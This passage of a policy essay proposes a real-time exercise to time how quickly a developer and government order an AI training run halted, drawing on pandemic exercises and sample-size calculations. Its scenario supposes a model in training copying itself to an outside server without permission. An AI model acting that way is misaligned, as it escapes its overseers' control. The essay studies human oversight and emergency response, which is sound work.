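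Governments that had already locked down once weren't reliably faster the second time. In autumn 2020, the Welsh government received advice on 5 October that it needed further restrictions, but its two-week lockdown began 18 days later, on 23 October. Scotland introduced strict local measures quickly and avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn. The two governments faced the same virus with similar experience, so even an exercise that accurately timed one government's decision would have been a poor guide to the other's.

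Exercises can also make officials too confident. Matt Hancock, the health secretary from 2018 to 2021, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that he had been reassured to hear about Exercise Cygnus and the board set up to act on it. But the board did not meet for a year from November 2018. The UK government's *About Exercise Cygnus* says that the government took forward actions on all 22 recommendations. Officials can take an action forward without finishing it, and a progress table cited by the Inquiry showed that 14 of the 22 recommendations were still incomplete in June 2020.

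One completed action, drafting a pandemic bill, probably did save time. Officials had a draft by January 2020, and in March Parliament passed emergency legislation within a week of its introduction. However, the lockdown began two days before that bill became law, so the legislation had not caused the lockdown's delay.

### An exercise that could time a halt

An exercise about AI could combine the clear definitions used at nuclear plants with the natural pace of Cygnus. The clock might start when an employee of a fictional developer receives a specific test result, such as evidence that a model in training has copied itself to an outside server. It would stop when someone with the necessary authority signs an order specifying the training run and when it must end.

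The exercise would run in real time to avoid the distortions of compressed time. Each run would need several days. Players could work from their usual desks and would call their own meetings, because a fixed timetable like COBR's would partly determine the result in advance.

The developer, the government and the rival power would each have a separate room. The government's players would learn about the test result only when the developer told them, so organisers could time how long the developer took to do so. RAND's games leave out this stage, which took at least 29 days in the Medicare breach. The rival's players could reply late, make demands or refuse to reply.

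The players representing the government would also have to draft the order and get real government lawyers to approve it. Officials in Crimson Contagion never worked out whether they could use the Defense Production Act, which gives the government some control over private industry, to make companies produce medical supplies. Similar uncertainty about the government's legal authority over an AI developer could delay a halt for days.

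Each further test would take a fixed time from the moment players ordered it, so no one would script when the truth comes out. If a test takes 20 hours, a group that orders it after one hour would have the result at hour 21, while a group that argues for two days first would have it at hour 68. The players' delay would cause that 47-hour difference, but the designers would choose the 20 hours and should base that figure on how long such tests take at real companies.

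The warning should be false in some runs. Otherwise a group could get an excellent time by ordering a halt at the first alarm, and other groups would hear that this was the right answer. Organisers would therefore need to grade accuracy as well as speed, as the nuclear regulator does.

Finally, organisers would randomly assign half of the groups thresholds for action, agreed in advance. One might require the developer to suspend training as soon as a model copies itself without permission, and the government to decide within 48 hours whether to extend the suspension. The other groups would face the same scenario without thresholds. Random assignment would make it unlikely that most of the experienced officials were in the groups with thresholds. If organisers also recorded when each stage began and ended, they could see which stages the thresholds shortened, such as verification or legal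 review.

### How many runs would it need?

To find out whether thresholds halve the median decision time, organisers would need about 66 runs that end in a halt. A standard formula for comparing two equal groups gives this number:

d = 4(1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (ln r)²

Here d is the total number of halts in both groups. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a difference when none exists, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The ratio r compares the rates at which the two groups order a halt. If decision times follow an exponential distribution, each group's rate stays constant over time. Halving the median time then means doubling the rate, so r is 2 and d is 65.3, which rounds up to 66.

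| Effect of thresholds on the median | r | Halts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by a quarter | 1.33 | 379 |
| Falls by half | 2 | 66 |
| Falls by three-quarters | 4 | 17 |

Runs without a halt don't count toward these totals. If only 60% of runs ended in a halt, organisers would need about 110 runs, with 1,650 players at 15 per run, to get 66 halts. At the pace of Robot Insurgency, 110 runs would take more than four and a half years, and RAND's sessions lasted only two hours. Runs with a false warning would add to the total.

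An experiment with only eight groups would usually miss a halving of the median time. If thresholds did halve it, all four groups with thresholds would finish before the four without them only one time in 15.

The exponential assumption implies very uneven decision times, with one group in ten taking more than 3.3 times the median. It also implies some very quick decisions, which tests and legal drafting would probably prevent. If real groups' times were closer together, fewer runs would be needed than this assumption suggests.

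An experiment like this would also give a rough estimate of the decision time itself. If the 33 halts in one half of the experiment had a median of six days, then under the same assumption the 95% range for the true median would be about 4.3 to 8.4 days. That would still be the median for players, not for real officials and executives.

### What the clock would still miss

Bargaining between states would be the hardest part to time. In a week-long run, organisers could record how long the American players take to contact the Chinese players and get a first reply, but they couldn't time a month of negotiations. If the American players refused to order a halt until China agreed to one, many runs would end with talks still going on. Those runs would each give only a minimum time, as the unanswered request in Crimson Contagion did.

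Running the exercise more times wouldn't solve this, because the team playing China would still be guessing how Beijing would behave. Organisers could delay the rival's replies by periods taken from diplomatic records, but they would then be setting the length of the negotiations themselves. Comparing groups with and without thresholds might still be useful for studying the American side's internal decisions, as long as the rival behaved the same way toward both.

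Domestic politics would also be hard to simulate. Cygnus had no live rolling news coverage, and Public Health England found that players relied on unsubstantiated assumptions about how the public would react. HHS recommended that future pandemic exercises examine the political side of managing an outbreak. Organisers of an AI exercise could add journalists, angry investors and members of Congress, but players' careers would still not be at risk.

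Players in an exercise also expect something to go wrong, so they would probably notice a warning sooner than people on an ordinary working day. A developer could reduce this problem by running an unannounced drill on its own staff. The company would place a simulated test result among the day's real ones for an engineer to find, record how long it took for someone with authority to order the training run suspended, and stop the drill before anyone carried out the order. This would be much closer to a nuclear plant's drill, with one organisation, real decision-makers and no foreign government to wait for.
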